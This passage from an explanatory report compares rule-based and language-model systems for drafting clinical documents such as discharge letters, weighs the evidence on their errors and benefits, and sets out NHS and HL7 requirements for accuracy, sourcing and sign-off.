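BT-45 could also report misleading times. In one scenario, staff tried three times to insert a line into a vein, starting at 13:53, and failed each time. If the last attempt, at 14:08, had worked, BT-45 would have reported that the line went in successfully at 13:53 after three attempts, because it recorded the attempts as a single event and gave that event's starting time. A letter for the example patient could contain a similar error. A template that joins her current dose to the date treatment began might produce "amiodarone 200 mg daily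 since 3 November". The dose and the date would each match her record, but she took three times that amount in the first week.

Reiter and colleagues also measured how much the events in BT-45's summaries overlapped with those in the experts'. The overlap was low, averaging 0.21 on a scale where 1 means identical content. Summaries closer to the experts' did not lead to better decisions, which is a reason to be cautious about judging a generated document by its similarity to a human one.

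### Suregen-2: wording attached to an ontology

Unlike BabyTalk's programs, which were research prototypes, Suregen-2 was a working product that German doctors used to write reports on procedures and findings. In *Suregen-2* (2003), Hüske-Kraus explains that earlier programs of this kind had been popular with users but had become almost impossible to maintain by 2000. He attached the wording to the classes of a medical ontology so that a developer could add a new disease without rewriting the program.

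His example is coronary artery disease (CAD), a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. In the ontology, CAD is a kind of disease, so it inherits the attributes of every disease, including its degree and the body parts it affects. Two templates describe it. One supplies the noun "single vessel disease" for degree 1, "two vessel disease" for 2 and "three vessel disease" for 3, or "CAD" if nobody has entered the degree.

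The other template builds a longer phrase. It takes the noun from the first template, adds the adjective "coronary", and puts a description of the narrowed places in brackets. The wording for those places comes from templates attached to the arteries themselves. For a patient with a degree of 2, the result is "coronary two vessel disease" followed by the bracketed list. (The system wrote in German, so the English is only a guide.)

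The same method could produce the interaction sentence in the example patient's letter. This invented version follows Suregen-2's notation, with a few additions:

```
(ToDescribe :a Prescription :as :NP
  :use (Noun-phrase
         :noun      (DescribeS (drug it) :as :noun)
         :attribute (Parenthesized
                      (DescribeS (dose it) :as :NP))))

(ToDescribe :a WarfarinInteraction :as :verb
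  :use (Case my :effect
         (:unspecified "to interact with")
         (:stronger    "to strengthen the effect of")
         (:weaker      "to weaken the effect of")))

(ToDescribe :a WarfarinInteraction :as :sentence
  :use (Main-Clause
         :subject   (DescribeS (newDrug it) :as :NP)
         :predicate (DescribeS it :as :verb)
         :object    (DescribeS (warfarin it) :as :NP)))
```

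The top template writes any prescription as a drug name with the dose in brackets. The middle one picks a verb based on the effect stored in the drug database. The bottom one assembles the sentence, and the program adjusts the verb ending to produce "Amiodarone (200 mg daily) strengthens the effect of warfarin (5 mg daily)."

The doses come from her record and the effect from the medical knowledge base. If the database lists the interaction without its direction, the letter will say that amiodarone "interacts with" warfarin, which is true but doesn't tell the GP what to expect. If an editor enters "weaker" by mistake, every letter for a patient on these two drugs will contain the same grammatical but false sentence. The template only describes the interaction, so somebody has to write another template to ask the GP for an INR test.

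Medical language made the templates harder to write than this example suggests. Doctors often replace a list of affected parts with a single term for the whole, sometimes in ways that the ontology's part–whole relations don't justify, so Hüske-Kraus had to write special rules for individual cases. Other rules supplied the usual medical term, such as "appendicitis" for an inflammation in the appendix.

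A first application, for cardiology, was in routine use by 2003. As the doctor filled in a form on screen, the program showed the resulting text after every click, so the doctor could notice a wrong entry at once. But Hüske-Kraus did not formally evaluate the system. He suggested that a good test would be to have a doctor read a generated report and enter its contents back into the system. Any difference between the original and re-entered data would show where the text had lost or distorted something.

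### CHICA: choosing which sentences to print

The Child Health Improvement through Computer Automation system (CHICA) has run in children's clinics in Indianapolis since 2004. It mostly selects from questions and reminders that people wrote in advance, rather than composing new prose. Dixon, Kasting and colleagues (2017) describe the process in *Health care providers' perceptions of use and influence of clinical decision support*. When a child arrives, CHICA fetches the medical record and applies hundreds of rules written in Arden Syntax to choose 20 yes-or-no questions, which the family answers on a tablet in the waiting room. The rules then use the answers and the record to select up to six prompts for the clinician. At the time of the study, CHICA printed these prompts on a worksheet with tick boxes, and staff scanned the completed sheet into the record.

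Because the sheet is limited to six prompts, the rules have to rank the prompts as well as check whether each applies. One child could easily have 15 relevant prompts, and priorities that someone set earlier determine which nine the doctor never sees.

Some prompts had blanks for patient data. In a trial of vaccine reminders, one group of clinicians received a short script that named the child and listed three recommended vaccines, with the purpose of each. The rule-written reminders tested in *Patient-specific computer-based decision support in primary healthcare* came in two lengths. A few words appeared on screen, such as "Atrial fibrillation—start warfarin?", and a fuller version giving the reason appeared when the clinician moved the cursor over them.

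The best evidence on CHICA concerns autism screening. Downs, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of a Computer-Based Decision Support Intervention on Autism Spectrum Disorder Screening*, paired four clinics and randomly chose one from each pair to use a new autism module. The module produced a standard questionnaire for parents of toddlers, scored it, alerted the doctor to any worrying result and printed follow-up questions. The other two clinics used CHICA without the module. Research assistants checked samples of medical records over two years.

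In the clinics with the module, the screening rate among sampled children rose from 0% before the trial to 68.4% (13 of 19) after six months and 100% (18 of 18) after two years. In the other clinics, the rate was 10.9% before the trial and 15.3% during it.

An effect of this size is unlikely to be chance, but the 100% figure is based on only 18 children. In CHICA's own data, only 980 (59%) of the 1,653 questionnaires it printed came back completed for it to score, though the researchers suspect that doctors scored others by hand. The trial also included just four clinics, and their patients differed. In the comparison clinics, 67% of sampled children were Hispanic, compared with 4% in the clinics with the module.

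Doctors acted on the results much less reliably. The questionnaires flagged 265 children, and doctors recorded a response for 151 of them (57%). They referred 52 for assessment. Fifteen of the 151 were later diagnosed with autism, so about nine in ten of the flags were probably false alarms, which may be why so many doctors ignored them. The original plan was to screen children at 18 and 24 months, but clinic leaders dropped the earlier screening within six months because doctors thought it was too much for families already completing another questionnaire.

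After the vaccine trial, Dixon and colleagues interviewed 18 clinicians about how they had used the prompts. Of the 13 who had received them, nine remembered noticing them. Some said they already knew which vaccines a child needed. Others rarely looked at the worksheet, because it was on paper and the rest of the child's record had moved to a laptop. One ignored a printed sheet about guns when she knew the family had none. Vaccination rates had still risen in the trial, perhaps partly because some nurses read CHICA's printout and told the doctor which vaccines were due.

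Downs, who led the autism study, also has a commercial interest in CHICA. *New software company improving primary care of children* identifies him as president of a company that the system's developers formed to sell it.

### Summaries of cancer histories

BT-Nurse drew mainly on coded data and monitor readings. The Report Generator, a program for cancer patients, also used facts from letters and hospital notes. Scott, Hallett and Fettiplace (2013) explain in *Data-to-text summarisation of patient records* that separate software first extracted these facts and combined them with test results and prescriptions into a "Chronicle". This was a network of events and the links between them, such as a biopsy that revealed a cancer or chemotherapy given because of it.

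To write a summary, the program starts with the type of event the reader has asked for, such as diagnoses. It then adds connected events, up to a depth that depends on how long the summary should be. A depth of 0 gives only the diagnoses, while a depth of 1 also includes what followed directly from each, such as surgery. The program usually gives each main event its own paragraph and describes the links between events with patterns like "Patient had [procedure] which revealed [problem]".

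This design makes some of the maintenance easy. To add the word "mastectomy", a developer only has to label it as a surgical procedure, and existing patterns will cover it. But a new type of event needs new patterns.

Scott and colleagues tested the summaries on 12 qualified doctors and nine final-year medical students. Each prepared to see two cancer patients, using the original records for one and three generated summaries for the other. They then answered ten questions, such as when chemotherapy started and where the cancer came back. One patient's records were 54 pages long, while two of her three summaries were about 300 words each. The participants did not know that a computer had written the summaries.

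They answered 80% of the questions correctly with the summaries and 75% with the full records, a difference that was not statistically significant. They took about half as long with the summaries, 6.1 minutes on average compared with 11.9. Of the 19 who filled in a questionnaire, 18 rated the summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for helpfulness, and 14 said they would use them to find information and then check it in the records.

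The time saving is convincing, but it doesn't show that rules produce especially good summaries. Any accurate two-page summary would probably be quicker to use than 54 pages, and the experiment didn't include a summary written by a person for comparison. The questions also covered major events in a cancer history, which the program was designed to report. Some participants wanted other details, such as whether pain was under control and whether the patient was generally well. With only two patients, the study could easily have missed a rare but serious error.

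### Where the errors come from, and what coverage costs

Rules prevent a program from inventing plausible facts. A rule-based generator would add "She had no bleeding in hospital" to her letter only if a template contained those words and the data triggered it. Reiter argues that developers therefore have full control over the text and can test and audit it, provided there are no software bugs. That condition matters because bugs caused most of the incorrect content in BT-Nurse.

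Wrong data also cause errors. Scott and colleagues use the phrase "garbage-in, garbage-out" for both mistakes in the record and mistakes in extracting facts from it. Rules that extract facts from free text are particularly error-prone. If a ward note says "warfarin stopped" and the program looks only for the drug's name, the letter may list warfarin as a current medicine.

Missing rules cause omissions. A GP who reads a fluent, well-organised letter cannot tell that the program covers two body systems out of ten, or that its author never considered an unusually small baby. One partial remedy is to state in the document what it covers.

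Once someone finds a fault, they can usually trace it to a line of code or a database entry and correct it for every future patient. Reiter's (2024) lecture slides list ease of fixing bugs as an advantage of rules. But until someone finds the fault, it affects every patient who meets the same conditions, as happened for years with the amiodarone alert in Boston.

The main drawback of these systems is the work needed to extend their coverage. Hüske-Kraus estimated that extending Suregen-2 from cardiology to another specialty, such as gastroenterology, would take about one person-year, and that matching each doctor's personal style could multiply the work. BT-45 described only about 45 minutes at a time in one type of ward, and its developers were still extending its ontology to about 1,800 concepts. CHICA has more than 400 rules, according to IU School of Medicine's *Child Health Improvement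 through Computer Automation (CHICA) System*.

These costs depend on the variety of documents, and hardly at all on how many the program writes. Reiter's company built a forecast generator for the Met Office, the UK's weather service, intended to cover 5,000 places. No team of forecasters could write that many, but a program can do it with one set of rules. The same approach suits appointment reminders and medicine lists. It suits accounts of complicated hospital stays much less, because each one needs facts that the last one didn't.

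Much of the evidence on these systems comes from the people who built them. Reiter also co-founded Data2Text, a business in the field that a larger company, Arria, bought in 2013. He presents his book as a personal view and says that writing the rules can take a lot of work.

CHICA is the clearest example of such a system staying in use. By 2018 it held data on more than 50,000 patients and nearly 350,000 visits, according to *Prevalence of pain reports in pediatric primary care and association with demographics*, and its developers have since extended it to child neurology. According to Reiter's slides, rule-based text is still popular where safety is critical. Researchers now test language models on neonatal records like those BabyTalk used, but hand-built templates are still an alternative in some fields. A 2026 study listed by Pulse Augur compares templates with language models for reports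 on remote cognitive remediation, a therapy for thinking skills such as memory and attention. François Portet, who also worked on BT-45, is one of its authors.

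## Documents drafted by language models

Unlike a rule-based generator, a language model can work from free text such as ward notes, but it is only one part of the system that produces a draft. In an AI scribe, speech-recognition software first turns the recording into a transcript, and the system may add facts from the patient record, such as the medicine list. The system then combines this material with a note template (the document's headings and layout) and written instructions to form the *prompt*, from which the model writes the draft. A system for discharge letters usually has no audio and starts from the record.

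### From sound to transcript

Developers usually judge speech recognition by its *word error rate*. They count the words that the software substitutes (S), deletes (D) and inserts (I), and divide by the number of words spoken (N):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Word error rate counts every error equally. If a patient says "There was no blood in my urine" and the software drops "no", that is one error in seven words, and dropping an "um" would count just as much.

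Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, tested how transcription errors affect the finished document, using about 52 hours of recordings from 272 simulated consultations. They mixed in background noise at three levels, transcribed the clean and noisy versions with the same software, and gave each transcript to the same language model with the same instructions. The model produced a structured summary of symptoms, warning signs and urgency. A second model then scored each summary from 1 to 5 against a list of facts that doctors had checked for that consultation. Summaries that scored 1 or 2 counted as unsafe, meaning they contained at least one major error that could put the patient at risk.

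With clean audio, 13.6% of summaries were unsafe. Steady noise from places such as offices and cafeterias nearly doubled that share, although it raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points. With other people's voices in the background, 66.9% were unsafe even at the quietest level tested.

The transcripts show how a few errors could matter a great deal. One patient could climb three or four flights of stairs before feeling breathless, but the noisy transcript had "steps" instead of "flights". Another had been in intense pain for two hours, which became two days in the noisy transcript. In a third transcript, the software added a question about blood in the stool and the words "I take Metformin" (a diabetes drug), neither of which was in the clean version.

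Jiang and colleagues reduced unsafe output at the loudest noise level by making the model attach a word-for-word quotation to each important fact. A program then deleted any fact whose quotation did not appear in the transcript. This catches facts that the model makes up but not mistakes in the transcript, because a quotation of an incorrectly transcribed phrase, such as "three or four steps", would still match.

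The noise was artificial, the study used one speech recogniser, and a model did the scoring, so the percentages don't predict how often a commercial scribe would fail. The comparison between clean and noisy versions is more reliable, because only the noise changed. *WER is Unaware* (2025) also concluded that word error rate is not enough to judge clinical safety.

### Choosing what the model reads

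A hospital stay can produce more text than developers want to pay a model to process, so they usually send only part of it. In *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026) describe a program they built for a neonatal unit in India. It drafts discharge summaries one section at a time, and for many sections it keeps only the last 8,000 characters of the source text. Nursing notes and vital signs reached that limit in at least half of the 401 admissions studied, so the model often did not receive text from the early part of a long stay.

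Another approach is to select records by date. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in three Taiwanese hospitals that takes laboratory results from the past 48 hours and radiology reports from the past 24. If the example patient's last INR test was three days ago, the model would not receive the result.

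A model can't select some of the facts a discharge summary needs, because the patient's other notes don't contain them. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) suggests that doctors often decide on follow-up only while writing the summary. This fits the Japanese finding that some of a summary's content exists only in the doctor's head.

### The template and the prompt

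*VeriFact* (2025) includes two short prompts for having a model write the part of a discharge summary that covers the hospital stay. The first is for writing the section from the supplied record text, and the second is for revising an existing draft using a new portion of the record. Repeating the revision can cover a record of any length, but each rewrite may lose or change a fact that the previous version had right. Neither prompt includes an instruction to leave out unsupported facts, although the Indian and Taiwanese prompts do.

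Developers sometimes give the model an example document to show the style they want. In the 2025 discharge summary study, Google's Gemini model wrote some incoherent passages, possibly because it had copied details from the example into the draft. A dose copied this way might be wrong for the new patient.

Template headings can also cause trouble, because the template requires text under a heading such as "Follow-up" even when the notes contain none. When a section is empty, Singh and colleagues' program searches related parts of the record for the missing facts, which reduced the typical number of missing sections from seven to three per baby. It then prints "Not documented during admission" under any heading that is still empty, so readers can at least see the gap.

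Developers usually improve prompts by trial and error, so they need fresh cases to test the result. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a project at a London hospital trust that used 43 hospital stays for development and nine for testing. If a fault affects one letter in 20, there is a 63% chance that none of nine letters would contain it.

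### Where the medical knowledge comes from

A language model learns medicine from training text of varying age and quality. An editor can look up the entry for amiodarone in a drug database, check its date and correct it, but can't do this with a language model. The model may also lack drugs and guidance that appeared after its training ended.

The other option is to supply medical knowledge in the prompt, such as an entry from a drug interaction database or a page of the hospital's guideline. Staff can read this material, check its date and replace it. But the model may still combine it with what it learned in training, even within a single sentence.

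It is hard to keep the two apart with instructions alone. The Taiwanese prompts include instructions to use only the supplied data and avoid inferences, but one also requires nursing recommendations, including priority interventions and what to monitor. Test results and wound measurements don't contain that advice, so much of it has to come from the model's training.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval automates the choice of what to supply. Software divides the reference material into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, which roughly represents its meaning. It does the same with a query, such as "warfarin and amiodarone after discharge". It then scores each passage *p* against the query *q*:

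$$\text{score}(q, p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

This score, called *cosine similarity*, is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The system adds the highest-scoring passages to the prompt. Here are some invented scores for a system that adds the top two.

| Passage | Score | In the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| INR testing for patients starting warfarin | 0.86 | Yes |
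| Old hospital guideline on warfarin with amiodarone, since replaced | 0.84 | Yes |
| Current guideline on warfarin with amiodarone | 0.83 | No |
| Amiodarone and the thyroid | 0.71 | No |

The top passage does not apply to her, because she has taken warfarin for some time. The next is out of date, but the formula does not account for a document's age or authority. Somebody has to remove old guidelines from the collection or add a date filter.

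Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts check each stage of this process for 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of medical exams. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages retrieved for each question were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. GPT-4o cited only 48.5% of the relevant passages it received, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B cited 27.4%.

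Retrieval made the answers slightly worse overall, lowering the share of GPT-4o's answers that the experts judged factual from 68.0% to 62.0%. Answers were a little more likely to include an essential fact when the system found a passage containing it and GPT-4o cited that passage (66.8%, against 63.7% without retrieval). They were less likely to include the fact when the system found the passage but GPT-4o did not cite it (58.8%, against 63.2% without retrieval). Irrelevant material may therefore have led the model to omit facts that it would otherwise have given.

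Kim and colleagues then improved the queries and filtered out irrelevant passages. In tests on other questions, all nine models did better than with ordinary retrieval, but the two strongest did no better than without retrieval. The questions had known answers, and a strong model's training may already be enough to answer them. The case for retrieval is stronger when a model needs a hospital's own guideline, which was not in its training data.

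Unlike a question, a letter doesn't begin with a typed query, so the software has to create one from the patient's record. If it searches only for "atrial fibrillation", it may miss an interaction between two of the patient's drugs. When both drugs already have codes, an exact lookup in an interaction database is safer than a similarity search.

### Re3Writer: retrieve, reason, refine

Re3Writer adds a *knowledge graph*, a network of linked medical concepts, to a model that writes discharge instructions for patients. In *Retrieval-Augmented and Knowledge-Grounded Language Models for Faithful Clinical Medicine*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained and tested Re3Writer on 35,851 sets of instructions from a Boston hospital's intensive care database.

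In the *retrieve* step, the program represents a patient's stay by its codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. It uses cosine similarity to find the 20 earlier patients with the most similar diagnoses, does the same for drugs and for procedures, and collects the instructions that doctors wrote for these patients.

The *reason* step uses a graph of all 11,208 codes in the data. The more often two codes occur in the same hospital stay, the stronger the link between them. A neural network then turns the graph into a set of numbers that reflect the new patient's record.

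In the *refine* step, the program decides for each word how much weight to give these sources:

$$h' = A(h, R) + \lambda_1 A(h, W) + \lambda_2 A(h, G)$$

Here *h* represents the text so far, *R* the patient's record, *W* the earlier instructions and *G* the graph. *A* is attention, the operation by which a transformer picks out the relevant parts of its input. The program recalculates λ₁ and λ₂, which lie between 0 and 1, for each word. They averaged 0.26 for the earlier instructions and 0.42 for the graph.

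Adding Re3Writer to a transformer raised its BLEU-4 score from 27.3 to 30.5. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a human version, on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding only retrieval gave 29.2 and adding only the graph gave 29.4, so either one alone produced most of the gain. Reviewers who compared 200 examples preferred Re3Writer's text for faithfulness in 43.5% of them and the plain transformer's in 25.5%, with the rest tied. They would have found 74% of Re3Writer's drafts helpful, compared with 32% of the plain transformer's.

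Those gains are large, but the starting point was weak because these models were far smaller than today's. Some of the input also came from discharge summaries that doctors had already written. The graph records which codes occur together but not why. It would probably link warfarin and amiodarone, because many patients with atrial fibrillation take both, but the link would not show that one drug strengthens the other. The earlier instructions pose a different risk because they contain other patients' doses.

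Ting, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Leaps Beyond the Seen*, replaced this kind of graph with paths through the UMLS, whose links have stated meanings. Their system scored higher than the alternatives they tested, but it writes discharge instructions from information available before admission, so it has to predict what will happen in hospital. That might help a ward plan ahead, but it would be a bad way to write the final letter.

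### Drafts with and without added knowledge

Newer studies have found gains from retrieval, but the gains depend on the task, the model and the rest of the input. *MED-COPILOT* (2026) tested several models on 1,000 intensive care notes, asking each model to write the plan from the rest of the note. Retrieval raised every model's scores, and the best results came from combining similar patients' cases with a graph of medical knowledge.

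However, those scores measured similarity to the doctor's written plan, a common weakness in this field. Of the 113 studies that Lyu and colleagues reviewed, 60 used BLEU and 74 used ROUGE, a similar measure. A letter wrongly saying that amiodarone "weakens" the effect of warfarin would score almost as well as one saying "strengthens".

*Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* used similar measures to test two ways of helping a small language model summarise a hospital stay, separately and together. Adding similar patients' cases to the long, unorganised notes made little difference. Condensing the notes into a short timeline raised BLEU-4 from 1.77 to 5.27, and adding the cases to the timeline raised it to 12.80.

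In *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction*, human reviewers found less benefit from a knowledge graph. ChatGPT listed diagnoses for 92 hospital notes, with and without relevant paths from the UMLS. With the paths, its reasoning was correct for 51 notes instead of 46. But it left out diagnoses in 15 notes instead of nine, a difference that could easily be chance. Gao, Li and colleagues found no overall difference in accuracy or reasoning scores in an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models and Medical Knowledge Grounding for Diagnosis Prediction*. They also note that choosing paths is hard partly because a typical UMLS concept has 368 others one link away, few of which matter for a given patient.

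Knowledge graphs also need to cover enough of their subject. In *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, doctors judged answers to 250 questions about recovery from surgery. A system using only a knowledge graph was right 56.0% of the time, compared with 94.8% for ordinary retrieval and 96.8% for a system that combined the two. The combined system's two-point advantage over ordinary retrieval could be due to chance.

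Retrieval can even break a system that otherwise works. In *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (Challa, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models wrote invented cancer records, and automatic checks tested their format, terminology and cancer staging. Retrieval raised one model's pass rate by 12.5 percentage points and had no measurable effect on another, while a third model stopped producing usable records. The records were not for real patients, but the results are a good reason to test retrieval again whenever a hospital changes its model.

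### Evidence from hospitals

Singh and colleagues compared the Indian neonatal program's summaries with those that doctors had written for the same babies, using 72 items that a good summary might contain. The program's summaries had 1,010 omissions and 31 unsupported statements, while the doctors' had 2,703 omissions and 54 unsupported statements.

There are several reasons to discount this result. The model that wrote the summaries, gpt-4o-mini, also did the scoring. The researchers had revised the prompts 15 times to reduce omissions, while the doctors were writing ordinary summaries with no list to satisfy. More than a third of the doctors' errors concerned vital signs, which a doctor might reasonably leave out for a baby who is well enough to go home. The paper's scores for avoiding invented content also conflict, with the program ahead in the abstract (0.95 against 0.78) and the doctors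 ahead in the discussion (0.738 against 0.692). The unit has not yet tested the program in everyday care.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* tested a program built into the record system of a Dutch academic hospital. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries, one by the program and one by a doctor, without knowing which was which. The program's summaries were as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the program's in 85.3%.

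The Taiwanese nursing program is in routine use. When a nurse selects a patient, it collects data from the hospital's various record systems, sends each section to Gemini 1.5 Pro with its own prompt, and displays the draft for the nurse to edit and confirm. Handover documents took an average of 3.5 to 4.3 minutes before the program was introduced, depending on the hospital and shift, and 1.2 to 2.5 minutes afterwards, including the nurse's review.

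Chen and colleagues estimate a saving of 474 to 981 hours a month across the three hospitals. This is probably too low, because it counts each patient once a month, whereas nurses wrote a new document every shift. The average saving was about a minute on each of about 107,000 documents in October 2024, or almost 1,900 hours in total. However, the comparison uses only one month of data from before the change.

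Nurses edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. This suggests that many nurses were reading them, but the study didn't analyse whether they were correcting errors or changing the wording, and it doesn't report accuracy. The time figures can't show how carefully nurses checked. Review takes up the same 87% of the total time for every hospital, shift and month, so the hospitals appear to have calculated its share rather than timed it separately.

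Some scribe companies also build licensed medical reference works into their products, so clinicians can look up a question without leaving the note. This keeps general medical knowledge visibly separate from what the patient said, and the clinician can read the source. But a doctor who doesn't think to ask about warfarin may get no warning, and the GP benefits only if the answer is included in the letter. A product that gives advice as well as taking notes may face stricter regulation as a medical device.

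### The example letter, with two faults

Suppose the example patient's INR was 2.4 the day before she started amiodarone and 3.4 on the morning she went home. The program collected her data before the laboratory released the later result. Here is part of an invented draft:

> This 71-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation started amiodarone in hospital and goes home on 200 mg daily. She continues warfarin 5 mg daily, and her INR is stable at 2.4. Amiodarone can raise the INR, but the effect settles within a few days. Please test once next week and then return to her usual interval. She is allergic to penicillin.

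The fault in the INR sentence comes from the patient's data. The 2.4 is in her record, but it predates the new drug, and a single result can't show that anything is stable. A better language model might have avoided the word "stable", but it could not have reported a result it never received. The program needs to check for new results when the doctor opens the draft and print the date beside each result.

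The advice about testing is medically wrong because amiodarone's effect on the INR can take weeks to peak, though the same advice might suit a drug that leaves the body quickly. The mistake could have come from the model's training or from a retrieved passage about a different drug, and a reader could not tell which from the letter.

Each fault makes the other harder to notice. The GP would have seen from an INR of 3.4 that the interaction had already begun, and correct advice would have led to more tests whatever her starting INR. With both faults, the GP would test her only once, in the first week, and could miss the peak.

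A safer design would have the model write only the account of the hospital stay and use rules to fill in the latest INR, its date and the interaction advice. Singh and colleagues' program already uses rules to insert identifiers, dates and the range of each vital sign.

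## What a machine-written clinical text must satisfy

The draft with the old INR is fluent and mostly true, so a hospital needs requirements more exact than "accurate" to reject it. No single document lists them all. In England, they come from professional rules on record-keeping, NHS England's guidance on AI scribes, and standards for discharge summaries and electronic documents. The scribe guidance doesn't strictly cover programs that write from the patient record without a recording, but the same risks arise with them.

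### Faithful to the sources, complete for the next reader

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, requires them to keep clear, accurate and legible records and to write them at the time of the events they describe. Data protection law is more specific, requiring personal data to be correct, not misleading and up to date, according to NHS England's information governance guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. "Her INR is stable at 2.4" reports a real result, but the result is two weeks old and the sentence misleads the GP. "Her INR was 2.4 on 2 November, before amiodarone, and 3.4 on 17 November" meets all three requirements. Researchers disagree about how much a draft may infer beyond such results.

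Accuracy in this legal sense differs from statistical accuracy, the share of outputs that an AI gets right. A program that writes 99 accurate letters in 100 has high statistical accuracy, but the hospital still has to correct the other one.

A letter can be faithful and still not help the GP decide what to do. "She goes home on warfarin and amiodarone" is true, but it leaves out when to test her INR, whether to change her warfarin, and who is monitoring the amiodarone. "Please test her INR by 24 November, then weekly until stable, and expect to reduce her warfarin" covers the first two.

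A list of headings can't guarantee that a discharge summary includes a particular test result. The Professional Record Standards Body's discharge summary standard, *Transfer of Care*, has 22 sections, of which six are mandatory, ten are required where the hospital has the information, and six are optional. Diagnoses and a clinical summary are mandatory, but investigation results are optional, so a discharge summary could meet the standard without giving any INR result.

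The standard's designers expected the record system to generate the diagnoses, medicines and results, and a person to add the clinical summary, the plan and the requested actions, such as the INR request. A program that drafts the whole letter therefore also writes the part that most needs judgement.

*Hospital discharge combined scenario and example discharge*, a model summary for another patient, records medicine changes in fields that would also suit amiodarone. The entry for a blood pressure drug gives the reason for the change, its date, and the old and new doses. The summary also lists a stopped drug with its replacement and includes a request for the GP to monitor the patient's blood pressure.

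### Negation, uncertainty and status

An AI scribe can record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, updated in July 2026 and written for organisations adopting scribes, classes this as a critical error. The GMC expects records to cover the drugs and tests a doctor proposed as well as those the patient received, and a letter has to distinguish between them. Some invented entries for the example patient show how a small change in wording can lose that distinction.

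| In her record | Sentence that keeps the meaning | Sentence that loses it |
|---|---|---|
| On 16 November she said she had had no bleeding | "She reported no bleeding on 16 November." | "Bleeding on warfarin." |
| A doctor suspected a chest infection; the X-ray was clear | "We suspected a chest infection, but her X-ray was clear." | "She had a chest infection." |
| Thyroid test requested, no result yet | "Her thyroid result is still outstanding." | "We checked her thyroid function." |
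| Doctors considered digoxin but did not prescribe it | "We considered digoxin but did not start it." | "Medicines: warfarin, amiodarone, digoxin." |

The sentence about her thyroid is the hardest to catch because it is almost true. A GP who reads it will probably assume the result was normal and won't look for it.

### Gaps, sources and dates

If the record has no answer, the letter should make that clear. HL7, the standards body behind FHIR, has a code for this, "UNK" (unknown). An example in HL7's *Consolidated CDA Release 2.1 StructureDefinition Publication*, a guide to electronic clinical documents, marks a section's author as unknown in the coded data and also states this in the readable text. For the example patient, the letter should include "Reason for choosing amiodarone: not recorded" rather than "We chose amiodarone because other drugs were unsuitable" if nobody recorded that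 reason, even though the UK licence makes it likely.

Missing data also differs from a negative finding. The model discharge summary contains the line "No Investigations requested", which is useful if a doctor confirmed it. A program that prints this line whenever it finds an empty table may be wrong, because the request may be in another system or not yet written down. Printing "No known drug allergies" because data is missing carries the same risk.

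Readers also need to be able to trace each statement to its source. NHS England says that hospitals should ask, before buying a scribe product, whether users can review the transcript and the clinical codes it assigns. In a discharge letter, the program could attach the laboratory report to "INR 3.4 on 17 November" so the doctor can open the report before signing.

Medical advice also needs a source and a date, because guidelines can go out of date and the data protection principle covers only personal data. The faulty draft gives neither for its claim that amiodarone's effect "settles within a few days". A line such as "INR advice: hospital anticoagulation guideline, reviewed March 2026" would let the GP check the claim.

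### A named person, and a way to correct errors

Under NHS England's information governance guidance, the user of a scribe is accountable for the accuracy of what enters the record. Users must check the output every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and correct mistakes before filing the text. NHS England also suggests ending the letter with a line saying that a scribe helped to write it and that a professional has reviewed it and takes responsibility.

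For the example letter, "Drafted by software; reviewed by Dr A. Example, cardiology registrar, 17 November" meets the requirement because the GP knows whom to ring. "Generated automatically, please verify" fails it by leaving the checking to someone who never saw the patient in hospital.

Some errors will get through anyway, and staff then need to correct any other records the incorrect information has reached. The hospital therefore has to know who received the letter and send them a replacement that clearly cancels the old one.

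If a doctor misspeaks and names the wrong diagnosis in a recorded consultation, the recording is still an accurate record of what the doctor said, so NHS England doesn't expect staff to alter it. But if they keep it, they must note the mistake so that nobody copies it into another document.

### How HL7 documents join text to codes

A discharge letter often has to serve both the GP and the GP's software. HL7's Clinical Document Architecture (CDA) puts material for both in one file. The header identifies the patient and the provider and records who authenticated the document. According to HL7's description, the body consists of sections, each with a narrative block for people to read and optional coded entries for software.

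Here is a shortened, invented section from the example letter:

```
<section>
  <title>Medicines</title>
  <text>
    <content ID="med1">Amiodarone 200 mg once daily</content>
  </text>
  <entry>
    <substanceAdministration classCode="SBADM" moodCode="EVN">
      <text><reference value="#med1"/></text>
      <statusCode code="active"/>
      <doseQuantity value="200" unit="mg"/>
      <consumable><manufacturedProduct><manufacturedMaterial>
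        <code code="703" codeSystemName="RxNorm"/>
      </manufacturedMaterial></manufacturedProduct></consumable>
    </substanceAdministration>
  </entry>
</section>
```

The `reference` line ties the coded entry to the sentence labelled `med1`. The `moodCode` attribute gives the entry's status. EVN marks something that has happened or is happening, while a request for a future INR test would have RQO. The `negationInd` attribute can negate an entry. The format can express most of the distinctions in the table above, provided the program fills it in correctly.

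HL7 recommends but does not require a link between an entry and its sentence, to reduce mismatches between text and codes. An entry may instead repeat the original words, which staff can compare with the narrative.

CDA also has a field for the person who signs, the legal authenticator. HL7's *StructureDefinition LegalAuthenticator* (2024) defines this person as a participant who has legally authenticated the document. FHIR documents have a similar field called the attester.

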